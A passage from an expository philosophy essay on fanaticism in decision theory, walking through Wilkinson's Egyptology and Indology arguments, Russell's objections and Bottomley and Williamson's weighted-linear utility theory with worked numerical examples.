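| 998 | no prize is enough |
| 999 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 9,999 | more than about 1,111 |
| 999,999 | more than about 1,001 |

With a past worth 999,999, the agent behaves almost exactly like an expected value maximiser, who would need a prize above 1,000. This is because the curve is nearly straight over the next thousand units. The agent still isn't a fanatic, since no prize with a probability below about one in a million beats the sure 1. But what it should choose today depends on how well the ancients lived.

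Beckstead and Thomas describe a related case, "Lingering doubt". The inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that their past was splendid, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. They must choose between an option that benefits everyone alive if the past was good and one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. Suppose the first benefit is worth 1,000 and the second is worth 1. Suppose also that the good past was worth 999,999 and the bad one 0, and that the conspiracy theory has a one in a million chance of being true. The agent with utility v/(1 + v) values the second option about 500 times as highly as the first. It therefore takes a long shot that an expected value maximiser would refuse, even though its utility function was supposed to keep it from taking long shots.

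These are real drawbacks of a bounded utility function, but many fanatics violate Background Independence too. The agents with square-root and logarithmic utility both violate it, so they also need to know about ancient Egypt to decide what to do.

### Lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas have a parallel argument that applies to every timid theory, whether or not it uses expected utility. It compares three prospects for creating happy lives:

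| Prospect | Lives with probability p | Lives with a further probability q | Lives otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let q be less than a trillionth of p, and let N be a trillion times n. Going from B to C slightly lowers the probability of creating any lives, from p + q to p, but vastly increases their number. Under a timid theory, C is no better than B in some such cases.

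Suppose the n lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy and would exist with probability p whatever anyone here does. If we do nothing, the result is A. Choosing B adds n lives with probability q, and choosing C adds N lives with probability p. Compared with B, C has more than a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives, but the timid theory still doesn't rank C higher.

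This is harder to accept than refusing one of the devil's trades. A fanatic with logarithmic utility would agree with the timid verdict if n had more than about twelve trillion digits, but a large enough N would change their mind. In some cases, no N is large enough to change the timid theory's verdict.

In the example, the distant lives exist in exactly the cases where C would succeed, so the population of the other galaxy has to be correlated with a lottery here. This is odd, because the populations of real galaxies presumably aren't correlated with our lotteries, and the correlation matters for whether the argument can rest on a general principle.

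### How uncertainty about the past can favour the long shot

Someone could accept Background Independence and still reject fanaticism, and would then choose the same way however valuable the past was. But people don't know how valuable it was, and Wilkinson shows that for some kinds of uncertainty about this, stochastic dominance alone makes the long shot better.

The result comes from Tarsney (2018). *Exceeding Expectations* separates an option's own payoff from a background payoff that the choice does not affect. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about the background payoff, which must be independent of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out.

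Suppose the options are a sure 1 and a 0.001 chance of 20,000. The agent's probabilities for the value of the past follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2,000, so they peak at a best estimate and fall by about 0.05% with each unit above or below it. For any level of total value, if the past alone reaches it, so do both options. If the past falls short, the sure 1 reaches that level only if the shortfall is at most 1, whereas the long shot reaches it if the gamble succeeds and the shortfall is at most 20,000.

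| Level of total value, relative to the best estimate of the past | Chance that the sure 1 makes the difference | Chance that the long shot makes the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 below | 1.7 in a million | 3.4 in a million |
| equal | 250 in a million | 500 in a million |
| 10,000 above | 1.7 in a million | 993 in a million |
| 30,000 above | under 0.0001 in a million | 3.4 in a million |

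The long shot is more likely than the safe option to lift the total to any given level, including those not in the table, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. For levels below the best estimate, it is always about twice as likely to make that difference. The sure 1 helps only when the total would otherwise fall less than one unit short of the level, which always accounts for 1/2,000 of the probability below that level. The long shot helps in almost 1/1,000 of that probability.

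A normal distribution would not have this effect, because its tails are too thin. The lower the level one considers, the larger the share of the probability below it that lies within one unit of it. If the standard deviation is 2,000, the sure 1 gives a better chance than the gamble of reaching any level more than a little over 3,000 below the best estimate. A wider normal distribution only moves that point further down.

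Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove a more general result. If two gambles have finite expected values, adding some independent background to both makes the one with the higher expected value dominate the other. The background can be a normal distribution mixed with a small thicker-tailed component, and it need not be enormous. An even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominates refusing the bet if the person's other finances have a suitable distribution with a standard deviation of $3,525. Gambles with a smaller probability of winning need far more background uncertainty. To compare a sure good of value v with a probability ε of a greater good, Wilkinson uses a background with a scale of at least v/ε, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for a sure good of value 1 and the odds in Dyson's Wager.

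### The Indology objection

Wilkinson's last argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which historians know less. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some sure good and some probability, the long shot is no better than the safe option, however large the prize.
2. By Background Independence, the long shot is still no better if the agent knows exactly what life in the Indus Valley was worth, whatever the figure is.
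3. If the agent's uncertainty about that figure has thick enough tails, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option for some prize, and so is better.
4. Years of excavation could remove the uncertainty. The agent knows beforehand that, whatever the archaeologists find, it will then conclude that the long shot is no better.

The agent must therefore rank the long shot higher today while knowing that it would withdraw this judgment whatever it went on to learn. Wilkinson calls this "deeply irrational". The problem is worse if the agent would prefer the safe option once it knew the facts. It would then choose the safe option after reading the excavation report, and because it currently thinks the long shot is better, it should pay to have the report burned unread.

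The long shot can be better overall even though it is no better for any particular past, because dominance compares the chances of reaching each level of total value, regardless of which past the total came from. In most cases the long shot leaves the total 1 unit lower than the alternative would, which reduces the chance of reaching a given level. Successes that start from much worse pasts offset this by raising totals that would otherwise have fallen below that level. Offsetting the loss at lower levels requires successes from even worse pasts, so there must be no limit to how bad the past could have been.

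If there is any such limit, the dominance disappears, because the safe option, unlike the long shot, is then certain to bring the total to at least 1 above the worst possible past. There surely is a limit for the Indus Valley, where a finite number of people lived for two thousand years. Wilkinson similarly concedes that an agent may know enough about Egypt to rule out the troublesome distributions. So the objection requires uncertainty about something much bigger than an ancient civilisation, perhaps the whole universe. It also requires the agent to give some probability to disvalue exceeding any given bound, which is a strong assumption for a case about archaeology.

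### An agent that partly escapes

An agent with the utility function 1 − e⁻ᵛ prefers a sure 1 to a 0.001 chance of any prize, however large, but satisfies Background Independence. Its utility rises towards 1 without reaching it, so a 0.001 chance of a prize has an expected utility below 0.001, while a sure 1 has a utility of 0.63. Adding b to every outcome multiplies each outcome's shortfall from 1, which is e⁻ᵛ, by e⁻ᵇ, so the ranking stays the same.

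The same reasoning works for an uncertain background B, as long as it is independent of the options and its tails are thin:

expected shortfall of (X + B) = expected shortfall of X × expected value of e⁻ᴮ

If the last term is finite, it multiplies the expected shortfall of both options by the same number. For a normal background with a standard deviation of 2,000, that number is e to the power 2,000,000, which is finite. The agent therefore prefers the safe option both before and after the excavations, so the Indology objection doesn't apply.

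With the thick-tailed background in the table above, the last term is infinite. Each one-unit step towards a worse past makes the shortfall about 2.7 times larger and only 0.05% less probable, so the sum grows without limit. Both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent can no longer use expected utility to choose between them. If the agent accepts stochastic dominance, it has to rank the long shot higher, and the objection applies in full.

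No background can make the long shot dominate while keeping this agent's expected utilities finite. Pomatto and colleagues define a dominant option as one with at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function whose expectations are well defined. If the long shot dominated and this agent's expected utilities were finite, the agent would have to rank the long shot at least as high as the safe option, yet the multiplication above would make it rank the safe option strictly higher. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) also uses exponential utility to test for dominance, and finds that when both options are gambles, a background with a thick tail only on the bad side does not guarantee that the one with the higher expected value dominates.

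The exponential agent is consistent and immune to fanaticism about gains, but because its utility has no lower limit, it is far more fanatical about losses than the expected value maximiser it was meant to improve on. It would accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of losing 231. An expected value maximiser would do so only if the possible loss were more than 10¹⁰⁰.

Russell proves that this is no accident. He shows that Background Independence, stochastic dominance, the sure-thing principle and some modest assumptions together imply fanaticism about gains, losses, or both. According to the sure-thing principle, if two prospects are equally good given that some event does not occur, their overall ranking matches their ranking given that it does. Within expected utility theory, the result follows because only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy Background Independence,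 and all of them are unbounded in at least one direction.

### Russell's criticism

Russell nevertheless finds neither the argument from distant space and time nor the Indology argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism.

The first argument relies on Separability, the principle that X is better than Y exactly when X together with any background is better than Y together with the same background. If the value of a world is just the total value in it, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance, even though it sounds like a plain statement of the idea that unaffected events don't matter. The proof adapts a 2009 result of Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which the philosopher Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics. Wilkinson gives a short version in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

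Two prospects depend on the same coin toss. Prospect H gives a St Petersburg gamble on heads and nothing on tails, and prospect T gives the same gamble on tails and nothing on heads. H and T are equally good because they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Now suppose that a distant galaxy also receives H's payoff, determined by the same coin toss and the same play of the gamble.

| Total value | Probability under H here and H far away | Probability under T here and H far away |
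| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The two columns go on forever and differ only in the first two rows, where one has an even chance of 0 and the other an even chance of 2. So T is better than H if H is going on far away, even though the two are otherwise equally good. Anyone who accepts totalism and stochastic dominance must therefore reject separability, whether or not they are fanatics.

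One can reject fanaticism and keep Separability by giving up totalism. In a model of Russell's, nearby events and distant events each have their own bounded utility, and an outcome's utility is the sum of the two. An agent with this utility function satisfies stochastic dominance, and its choices don't depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. But because each utility is bounded, once a distant galaxy contains enough value, no further improvement there could make up for a large enough loss here. Someone who thinks a happy life is worth the same wherever it is will not accept that.

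The Indology argument depends on a different principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection. If X would be no better than Y whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then X is no better than Y now. Fanatics cannot accept this principle either. Because they think a large enough prize can make up for any low probability, they can build a version of the St Petersburg gamble that is better than every one of its own prizes. Suppose there are two such gambles, independent of each other, and the second has slightly better prizes, so that it dominates the first. Once a fanatic learns which finite prize the second gamble yields, the first gamble, still unplayed, is better than that prize. So the fanatic ranks the second gamble higher while knowing that learning its result will reverse the ranking, whatever the result is. Wilkinson found this same pattern deeply irrational in the fanatic's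 opponents.

Negative Reflection also rules out incomparable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a mountain hike and a one-person show are incomparable, and adding a free sticker to one of them doesn't change that. Prospect Y gives the hike and a sticker on heads, and the show on tails. Prospect X gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. Y is better, because it gives the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker. But whichever way the coin lands, what Y gives is not better than what X gives. Russell would rather give up incomparability, but many philosophers would not.

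This criticism damages the Indology argument more than Beckstead and Thomas's. Russell notes that theirs needs only Simple Separability, which covers prospects and backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes and is consistent with stochastic dominance. He objects that the obvious reason for believing it, that unaffected events are irrelevant, also supports the full principle, which is false. But Beckstead and Thomas say in a footnote that they can tolerate modest violations of separability and object only to dramatic ones. Their example needs no infinite gambles, and it remains hard to believe that a trillion times the chance of a trillion times the lives is no improvement. The Indology argument does need a background with infinitely many possible values, and in exactly those cases Negative Reflection causes problems for fanatics.

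### Wilkinson's answer: independent backgrounds only

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that full Separability must be rejected, but doesn't want to restrict it to backgrounds with finitely many possible values. Under that restriction, a choice today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg gamble. The restriction also wouldn't cover ordinary ignorance, since even someone who is sure that ancient Egypt's value was between 0 and 1,000 leaves infinitely many values open.

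Wilkinson proposes instead that Separability holds when the background is probabilistically independent of both options. This blocks the contradiction, because H in the distant galaxy depends on the same coin as the options H and T. It also removes the support for Beckstead and Thomas's example, which relies on a correlated background. The argument from the thick-tailed background still applies, because that background is independent of the options. With that background, the long shot dominates, so by the restricted principle it must also be better without the background, as fanaticism claims.

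Wilkinson says that, as far as he can tell, the restricted principle is compatible with stochastic dominance and fanaticism. He is right, because all three principles hold if we rank X above Y whenever some independent background would make X dominate Y. Pomatto and colleagues show that adding further independent noise never undoes dominance. So if one background made X dominate Y and another made Y dominate X, adding both would make each dominate the other, which is impossible. The ranking is therefore consistent, though it leaves some pairs unranked.

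Is there a reason to accept the restricted principle that doesn't also support the full one? Wilkinson considers four:

- **Keep as much as possible.** Unaffected events should be irrelevant as widely as stochastic dominance and transitivity allow.
- **Hedging.** A correlated background can double a bet or cancel it out, so someone who cares about risk has a reason to treat it differently. Wilkinson rejects this justification, because the restricted principle leaves almost no room for caring about risk.
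- **An infinite sure-thing principle.** If X is at least as good as Y given each of any number of possible events, then X is at least as good overall. Wilkinson rejects this too, because two independent St Petersburg gambles bring it into conflict with fanaticism.
- **The "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle".** This is the same rule, but it applies only if each event leaves the agent with the same pair of options, up to a constant added to both. Wilkinson accepts it on the ground that no evaluatively relevant difference then remains between the events.

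The first reason is sensible, but it doesn't single out independence. The exponential agent could say that unaffected events are irrelevant as long as they are independent and thin-tailed. That restriction is also consistent with stochastic dominance. Wilkinson could reply that people's actual uncertainty may have thick tails, but then the choice of restriction depends on that claim as well as on the thought that Egypt is irrelevant.

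The fourth reason offers less support than it seems to. If every event leaves the same pair of options with a constant added, then the overall choice is that pair plus an independent background. So once we grant Background Independence, the shifted principle amounts to the claim that an independent background never reverses a ranking, which is half of the principle it was supposed to justify. The claim may well be true, but it only restates what someone who doubts Separability for independent backgrounds already doubts.

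The argument for fanaticism also needs the other half, which goes from a ranking with the background to a ranking without it. The shifted principle implies that the safe option is not at least as good as the long shot, but the two could still be incomparable, since Wilkinson doesn't assume that all options are comparable. Tarsney's own view allows for this. He holds that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options, so an agent with little background uncertainty may choose either option, while one with enough of it must take the long shot. Wilkinson finds this dependence on background uncertainty absurd, but Tarsney regards it as a principled way to separate ordinary risks from Pascal's mugging.

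Independence is a principled distinction, and it fits the case that gave the objection its name, since what happened in Egypt has nothing to do with whether positronium research will succeed. But the restricted principle implies much more than fanaticism. Together with stochastic dominance, it yields almost every verdict of expected value theory, as Wilkinson acknowledges, because for any option with a higher expected value, some independent background makes that option dominate. Under these premises, it is a mistake to save one person for certain rather than take an even chance of saving three. Anyone who thinks this much caution is permissible already has a reason, unrelated to tiny probabilities, to reject the restricted principle.

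## Bottomley and Williamson's reply, and their own theory of risk

Many people would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving three, and see nothing irrational in that. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) set out a decision theory for people who choose this way. In January 2025 they published *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, their reply to Wilkinson.

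Bottomley is at Princeton. Williamson (a different person from the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson) teaches at Columbia and was previously a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, according to Williamson's page, *Timothy Luke Williamson*. Wilkinson thanks Williamson for detailed comments on the original defence of fanaticism.

If people have independent reason to accept Bottomley and Williamson's theory, and it also lets them refuse the long shot, it would seriously challenge Wilkinson's claim that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

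### An average in which some outcomes count for more

Expected utility theory counts each outcome in proportion to its probability. Weighted-linear utility theory gives each outcome a second number, its weight, which is always above zero, and counts the outcome in proportion to its probability times its weight:

worth of a prospect = sum of (probability × weight × utility) ÷ sum of (probability × weight)

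The calculation works like a course grade in which the exam counts double. If a gamble offers an even chance of utility 10 or 0, and both outcomes have the same weight, it is worth 5, as in expected utility theory. If the 0 has weight 2 and the 10 has weight 1, the gamble is worth 5 divided by the average weight of 1.5, or about 3.3, so the agent would rather have a sure 4. A sure outcome is always worth its own utility, because its weight cancels out.

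The economist Chew Soo Hong published this formula in 1983. Economists call it weighted expected utility and still study it, for instance in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Bottomley and Williamson offer what they call "a novel normative interpretation" of it, as an account of how a rational agent may choose.

Bottomley and Williamson think expected utility theory forbids too many reasonable preferences. The best-known candidates come from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would refuse to swap $1 million for certain for an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and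 nothing in the second. Because both options share it, it doesn't affect which has the higher expected utility.

Weighting the outcomes allows both preferences. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0 and weight 2, $1 million has utility 0.88 and weight 1, and $5 million has utility 1 and weight 1.

| Option | Expected utility | Weighted-linear worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million for certain | 0.880 | 0.880 |
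| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.097 | 0.0512 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.100 | 0.0526 |

With these utilities, an expected utility maximiser takes the chance of $5 million in both choices. The weighted-linear agent takes the sure $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, as Allais's subjects do.

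### Buchak's theory and the price of a coin toss

Philosophers already had a theory that permits these preferences, the risk-weighted expected utility theory that Lara Buchak published in 2013. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, credits much of its promise to its handling of Allais's cases. In Buchak's theory, as Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains, an outcome's contribution depends on the probability of getting something better as well as on its own probability. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

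u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × r(chance of at least u₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × r(chance of at least u₃) + …

For a cautious agent, r(p) is less than p. Buchak suggests r(p) = p² as a reasonable example. Wilkinson applies the theory to a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble has a slightly higher expected number of cures, 1.01. But with r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 101 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, so the agent cures the one person.

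This caution does not by itself prevent fanaticism. If utility has no ceiling and r(p) = p², a prize with probability ε beats a certain utility of 1 once the prize's utility exceeds 1/ε². At the odds in Dyson's Wager, the prize has to be above 10²⁰⁰ instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Only an r that drops to zero for small enough probabilities would rule the gamble out.

Williamson and Bottomley make a different objection, that Buchak's theory violates an axiom called Betweenness. In their version of the axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. Economists often start from another version, on which a random mixture of a better and a worse option always ranks between the two. *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (2024) explains that this version implies indifference to mixing if the ranking of options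 is complete, transitive and continuous.

An agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a sure 1 and an even chance of 4 or nothing, since 4 × ¼ = 1. If a fair coin decides which of the two the agent gets, it has a ¼ chance of 4, a ½ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of 0. The ¾ chance of getting at least 1 contributes 9/16, and the ¼ chance of getting a further 3 contributes 3/16, for a total of 0.75. So the agent would give up as much as a quarter of a unit to avoid the toss, even though it knows that either result would give it something it values at exactly 1.

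In weighted-linear theory, mixing two prospects that are both worth m always gives a prospect worth m. The value of each prospect is a fraction whose numerator is m times its denominator. Mixing the prospects averages the two numerators and the two denominators in the same proportions, so the new numerator is still m times the new denominator.

Economists often draw prospects over three outcomes as points in a triangle and join the points that an agent ranks equally. Under expected utility theory, the resulting lines are straight and parallel. Betweenness requires the lines to be straight but allows them to fan out, which is how weighted-linear theory fits Allais's choices. In Buchak's theory the lines can curve, and wherever they do, some mixture of two equally ranked prospects ranks above or below both.

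Bottomley and Williamson call Betweenness a compelling requirement of rationality and say that philosophers have overlooked it. The coin toss shows its appeal, since neither result would leave the agent worse off by its own standards. One possible counterexample is a parent with one treat and two children, who may think it best to flip a coin even though it would be equally good for either child to have the treat. This example carries little weight in a dispute conducted on Wilkinson's terms, because the coin matters there for its fairness to the children, and a totalist who ranks outcomes only by the total value in them has already set fairness aside.

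### Loose change and millions

Bottomley and Williamson also object that expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both require an agent to have the same attitude to risk whether the stakes are small or large. They want to allow stakes-sensitive attitudes, so that a person can reasonably be relaxed about small gambles and cautious about large ones.

The objection makes sense if utility measures how good the outcomes are, and so cannot be adjusted to express caution. Multiplying every utility by ten then multiplies the value of every option by ten in both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, so the ranking does not change. The objection may look unfair to expected utility theory if utility can also express caution, because the agent with logarithmic utility took an even chance of tripling a small good but refused the same odds of tripling a large one.

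In weighted-linear theory, the weights can do this while utility stays equal to value. In an example that is not Bottomley and Williamson's, an agent's utility is the number of lives saved. Outcomes of up to 1,000 lives saved have weight 1, and larger ones have weight 1,000 divided by the number of lives, so saving 10,000 people has weight 0.1.

| Lives saved for certain | Alternative | Worth of the alternative | Preferred |
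| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | half chance of 3 | 1.5 | the gamble |
| 100 | half chance of 300 | 150 | the gamble |
| 1,000 | half chance of 3,000 | 750 | the sure rescue |
| 10,000 | half chance of 30,000 | 968 | the sure rescue |

When no more than 1,000 lives are at stake, this agent maximises the expected number of lives saved. Above that number, it becomes cautious and then extremely cautious.

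No expected utility maximiser has exactly these preferences. The agent is indifferent between saving 750 people for certain and a half chance of saving 3,000. An expected utility maximiser with that indifference would stay indifferent if both probabilities were divided by ten. But this agent values a 10% chance of saving 750 at 75 lives and a 5% chance of saving 3,000 at about 52, so it prefers the 10% chance.

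Stakes-sensitivity is less clearly attractive in ethics than it is for money. Someone who bets freely with coins but refuses to bet their house may only be recognising that their last $100,000 matters more to their life than another $100,000 would, which diminishing marginal utility already explains. The example supports weights as well only if people remain more cautious at high stakes even when every unit is equally valuable. Perhaps many do. Someone who would risk one life for an even chance of saving three might well hesitate to risk a million lives for an even chance of saving three million. But Wilkinson would trust this intuition about very large numbers no more than the others.

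### Refusing the long shot

A simpler set of weights shows how the theory can avoid fanaticism. This is again only an illustration. Let utility equal value v, from zero upwards without limit, and let the weight be 1/(1 + v). A chance p of a prize v, with nothing otherwise, is then worth

p × v/(1 + v) ÷ (p/(1 + v) + 1 − p)

As the prize grows, the numerator approaches p and the denominator approaches 1 − p, so the gamble's worth rises towards p/(1 − p) but never reaches it. A 0.001 chance of any prize is therefore worth less than about 0.001001, and never beats a sure 1. The agent refuses Dyson's Wager however many blissful lives it offers, even though each extra life adds the same utility.

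The agent who refuses the long shot here ranks every pair of prospects exactly as the expected utility maximiser described earlier does, whose capped utility is v/(1 + v), even though this agent's utility appears to have no cap. To see why, let b be the probability-weighted average of v/(1 + v) over a prospect's outcomes. The top of the fraction is b, and the bottom is 1 − b, because 1/(1 + v) = 1 − v/(1 + v). So the prospect is worth b/(1 − b), which rises whenever b does, and b is the prospect's expected capped utility.

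More generally, suppose utility u runs from zero upwards without limit, and the weights are w. If we replace each utility by u/(1 + u), which never reaches 1, and each weight by w × (1 + u), then every prospect that was worth V is worth V/(1 + V), so the ranking does not change. An agent's preferences therefore don't determine whether its utility has a ceiling in weighted-linear theory, as they do in expected utility theory. Anyone who counts the lack of a ceiling as an advantage needs a reason from outside the agent's preferences for calling one description the right one. A totalist might have such a reason, if utility is supposed to be value itself.

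The weights are also tightly constrained. If utility has no upper bound, the agent avoids fanaticism only if weight times utility stays below some limit as prizes grow.

To avoid both fanaticism and violations of stochastic dominance, the weight of very large prizes has to fall in inverse proportion to their utility, as it does for the two agents above. If the weights are 1/√(1 + v), they fall too slowly, and the agent is a fanatic again, preferring a 0.001 chance of a prize to a sure 1 once the prize passes about 998,000. Weights of 1/(1 + v)² fall too fast. An even chance of 1 is then worth 0.2, while an even chance of 10 is worth only 0.08, so the agent violates stochastic dominance by valuing the gamble less when its prize is raised.

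When the weights do fall in this way, a chance p can be worth at most a fixed number times the odds, p/(1 − p). That number is 1 for the agent with weight 1/(1 + v) and 1,000 for the agent whose weights start falling at 1,000 lives.

| Chance of success | Limit on worth, weight 1/(1 + v) | Limit on worth, weights falling from 1,000 lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
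| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 999,000 |

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives a case that counts against the lower rows. One donation certainly saves a thousand people, and the other has a 0.9 probability of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Barrett, who opposes fanaticism, thinks the second is clearly better and uses the case against bounded utility. The agent with weight 1/(1 + v) chooses the first, and would do so even if it saved only ten people. The other agent chooses the second if the first saves a thousand people, but not if it saves ten thousand. Raising that agent's fixed number helps, but it also makes the agent accept longer odds. If the number is a trillion, the agent prefers the 0.9 chance to saving up to nine trillion lives for certain, but it will also give up one sure life for odds only slightly better than one in a trillion.

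### How the theory fares against the four arguments

Wilkinson's continuum argument needs the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for some fixed cut in probability. Bottomley and Williamson note in a footnote that an opponent of fanaticism can deny this premise. They are right, and Wilkinson had said much the same. The difficulty is to explain at what point we should stop accepting a lower probability in exchange for a larger prize.

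In Barrett's series, each step multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, so after 6,000 steps the chance is less than one in 10²⁶. Barrett thinks each trade is an improvement as long as it does not take the probability from non-negligible to negligible. That boundary is vague, like the one between a heap of sand and a few grains, which is why no single step seems to cross it. On this view the continuum argument is a sorites paradox, and everyone knows that such arguments fail, even though philosophers disagree about why.

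A weighted-linear theorist can't use this explanation, because in that theory no probability is negligible, and every increase in the chance of a prize makes a gamble more valuable. The theorist stops accepting trades because the largest acceptable cut in probability shrinks as more is at stake, just as it does with a capped utility function. This makes the theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas proved that any transitive theory that avoids recklessness must be timid.

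Weighted-linear theory does better on Wilkinson's second argument. The theory has no cut-off in probability, because a prospect's worth changes smoothly with its probabilities. It rejects scale independence instead, and stakes-sensitive attitudes to risk are a reason to do so. Anyone who thinks people may reasonably be more cautious with millions than with loose change must reject scale independence even when no tiny probabilities are involved.

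Wilkinson's objection about double-dipping still applies, because a totalist whose units are only a convention has no basis for choosing the figure of 1,000 lives. But the objection applies equally to fanatics with logarithmic utility.

The theory is open to the argument from ancient Egypt, because the value of the unaffected past can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose the agent has utility v and weight 1/(1 + v), and the past was worth 999,999. A sure 1 brings the total to 1,000,000. For a 0.001 chance of a prize, as the prize grows, the top of the fraction approaches 0.999999 and the bottom approaches 0.000000999. The gamble's worth therefore approaches 1,001,000, so the agent prefers the gamble if the prize is large enough. With an empty past, the agent prefers the sure 1.

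Barrett gives an example in which the unaffected lives vary with the gamble. The agent can add one life for certain or take a gamble that adds 1,000 lives in the first of five equally likely cases and none in the other four.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffected lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
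| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Counting the unaffected lives, the sure life gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, so it stochastically dominates the sure life. Without the unaffected lives, the agent with weight 1/(1 + v) values the gamble at less than 0.25 and prefers the sure life. It therefore has to reverse its preference because of lives that its choice cannot affect. Barrett replies on behalf of all opponents of fanaticism that fanatics violate separability too, because Russell showed that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

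Could other weights do better? Russell's proof that Background Independence leads to fanaticism about gains or losses uses the sure-thing principle, and weighted-linear theory gives that principle up. This might seem to leave an opening, but it doesn't. Suppose that weights and utilities vary continuously over all values, positive and negative, that the agent respects stochastic dominance, and that adding the same amount to every outcome never changes its ranking. Shifting the weights and utilities by any amount must then produce another description of the same ranking. Only straight lines and exponentials behave in this way without giving some outcome a negative weight. After stochastic dominance has removed the unsuitable combinations, the agent must rank prospects either by expected value or by

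expected value of e^(aX) ÷ expected value of e^(−cX)

where X is the value the prospect yields, and a and c are numbers of zero or more that are not both zero. If a is above zero, a tiny chance of a large enough prize makes the top as big as one likes, and the agent is a fanatic about gains. If a is zero, the agent is the exponential maximiser from the argument about the Indus Valley, which is a fanatic about losses. A weighted-linear agent that is fanatical about neither therefore has to care about Egypt.

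That failure at least lets it avoid the Indology objection as Wilkinson states it. The objection assumes that whatever the archaeologists find, an opponent of fanaticism will prefer the safe option, or at least not prefer the long shot. But an agent that violates Background Independence may well prefer the long shot after some findings and the safe option after others. In that case, it would not be odd for the agent to be undecided, or to lean towards the long shot, before the excavation.

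But the objection assumed that an agent should not rank one option above another while knowing that it will withdraw that judgment whatever it learns. The agent with Allais's preferences does this. Suppose that an event with an 11% chance has to occur before any prize is available. If it occurs, one option pays $1 million for certain and the other has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. Before the agent learns whether the event has occurred, the first option gives an 11% chance of $1 million and the second a 10% chance of $5 million, and the agent prefers the second. If the event occurs, the agent prefers the sure million, worth 0.88, to the gamble, worth about 0.83. If it does not occur, both options yield nothing. The agent therefore prefers the gamble at the start, even though it knows that it will not prefer it once it learns whether the event has occurred.

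This violates the principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. Fanatics violate it too, but with versions of the St Petersburg gamble, which have infinitely many possible prizes, whereas this case needs only three sums of money. Defenders of Allais's preferences have long faced this kind of reversal, and some think a rational agent can handle it by making a plan and sticking to it. Still, an opponent of fanaticism who adopts weighted-linear theory to permit these preferences can hardly object that fanatics sometimes change their minds predictably.

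Wilkinson does not seem to have answered Bottomley and Williamson in print. Wilkinson's later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* responds to Russell and Goodsell. Wilkinson does not object to risk aversion as such, and argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* against the claim that cautious theories end up agreeing with expected value theory once an agent faces many choices. The theories can still disagree, for example, when the stakes are particularly high or when the agent is near the end of life.

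In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a fanaticism limited to rescue cases and says the argument is compatible with some forms of risk aversion, and even with some ways of discounting small probabilities. If so, showing that risk aversion is rational would not refute every version of fanaticism.

### When outcomes can also be terrible

The illustrations so far have started from zero. Totalism also allows for any number of lives of suffering, and this is a bigger problem for weighted-linear theory than any of Wilkinson's four arguments.

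If utility still equals value and good outcomes still have weight 1/(1 + v), but every bad outcome has weight 1, then an even chance of −1,000 or 0 is worth −500. Improving the better outcome from 0 to 1 lowers its weight from 1 to 0.5. The numerator is then −499.75 and the denominator is 0.75, so the prospect is worth about −666. The agent would rather save nobody than one person in the good case, because saving someone reduces the weight of that case and so increases the disaster's share of the total weight.

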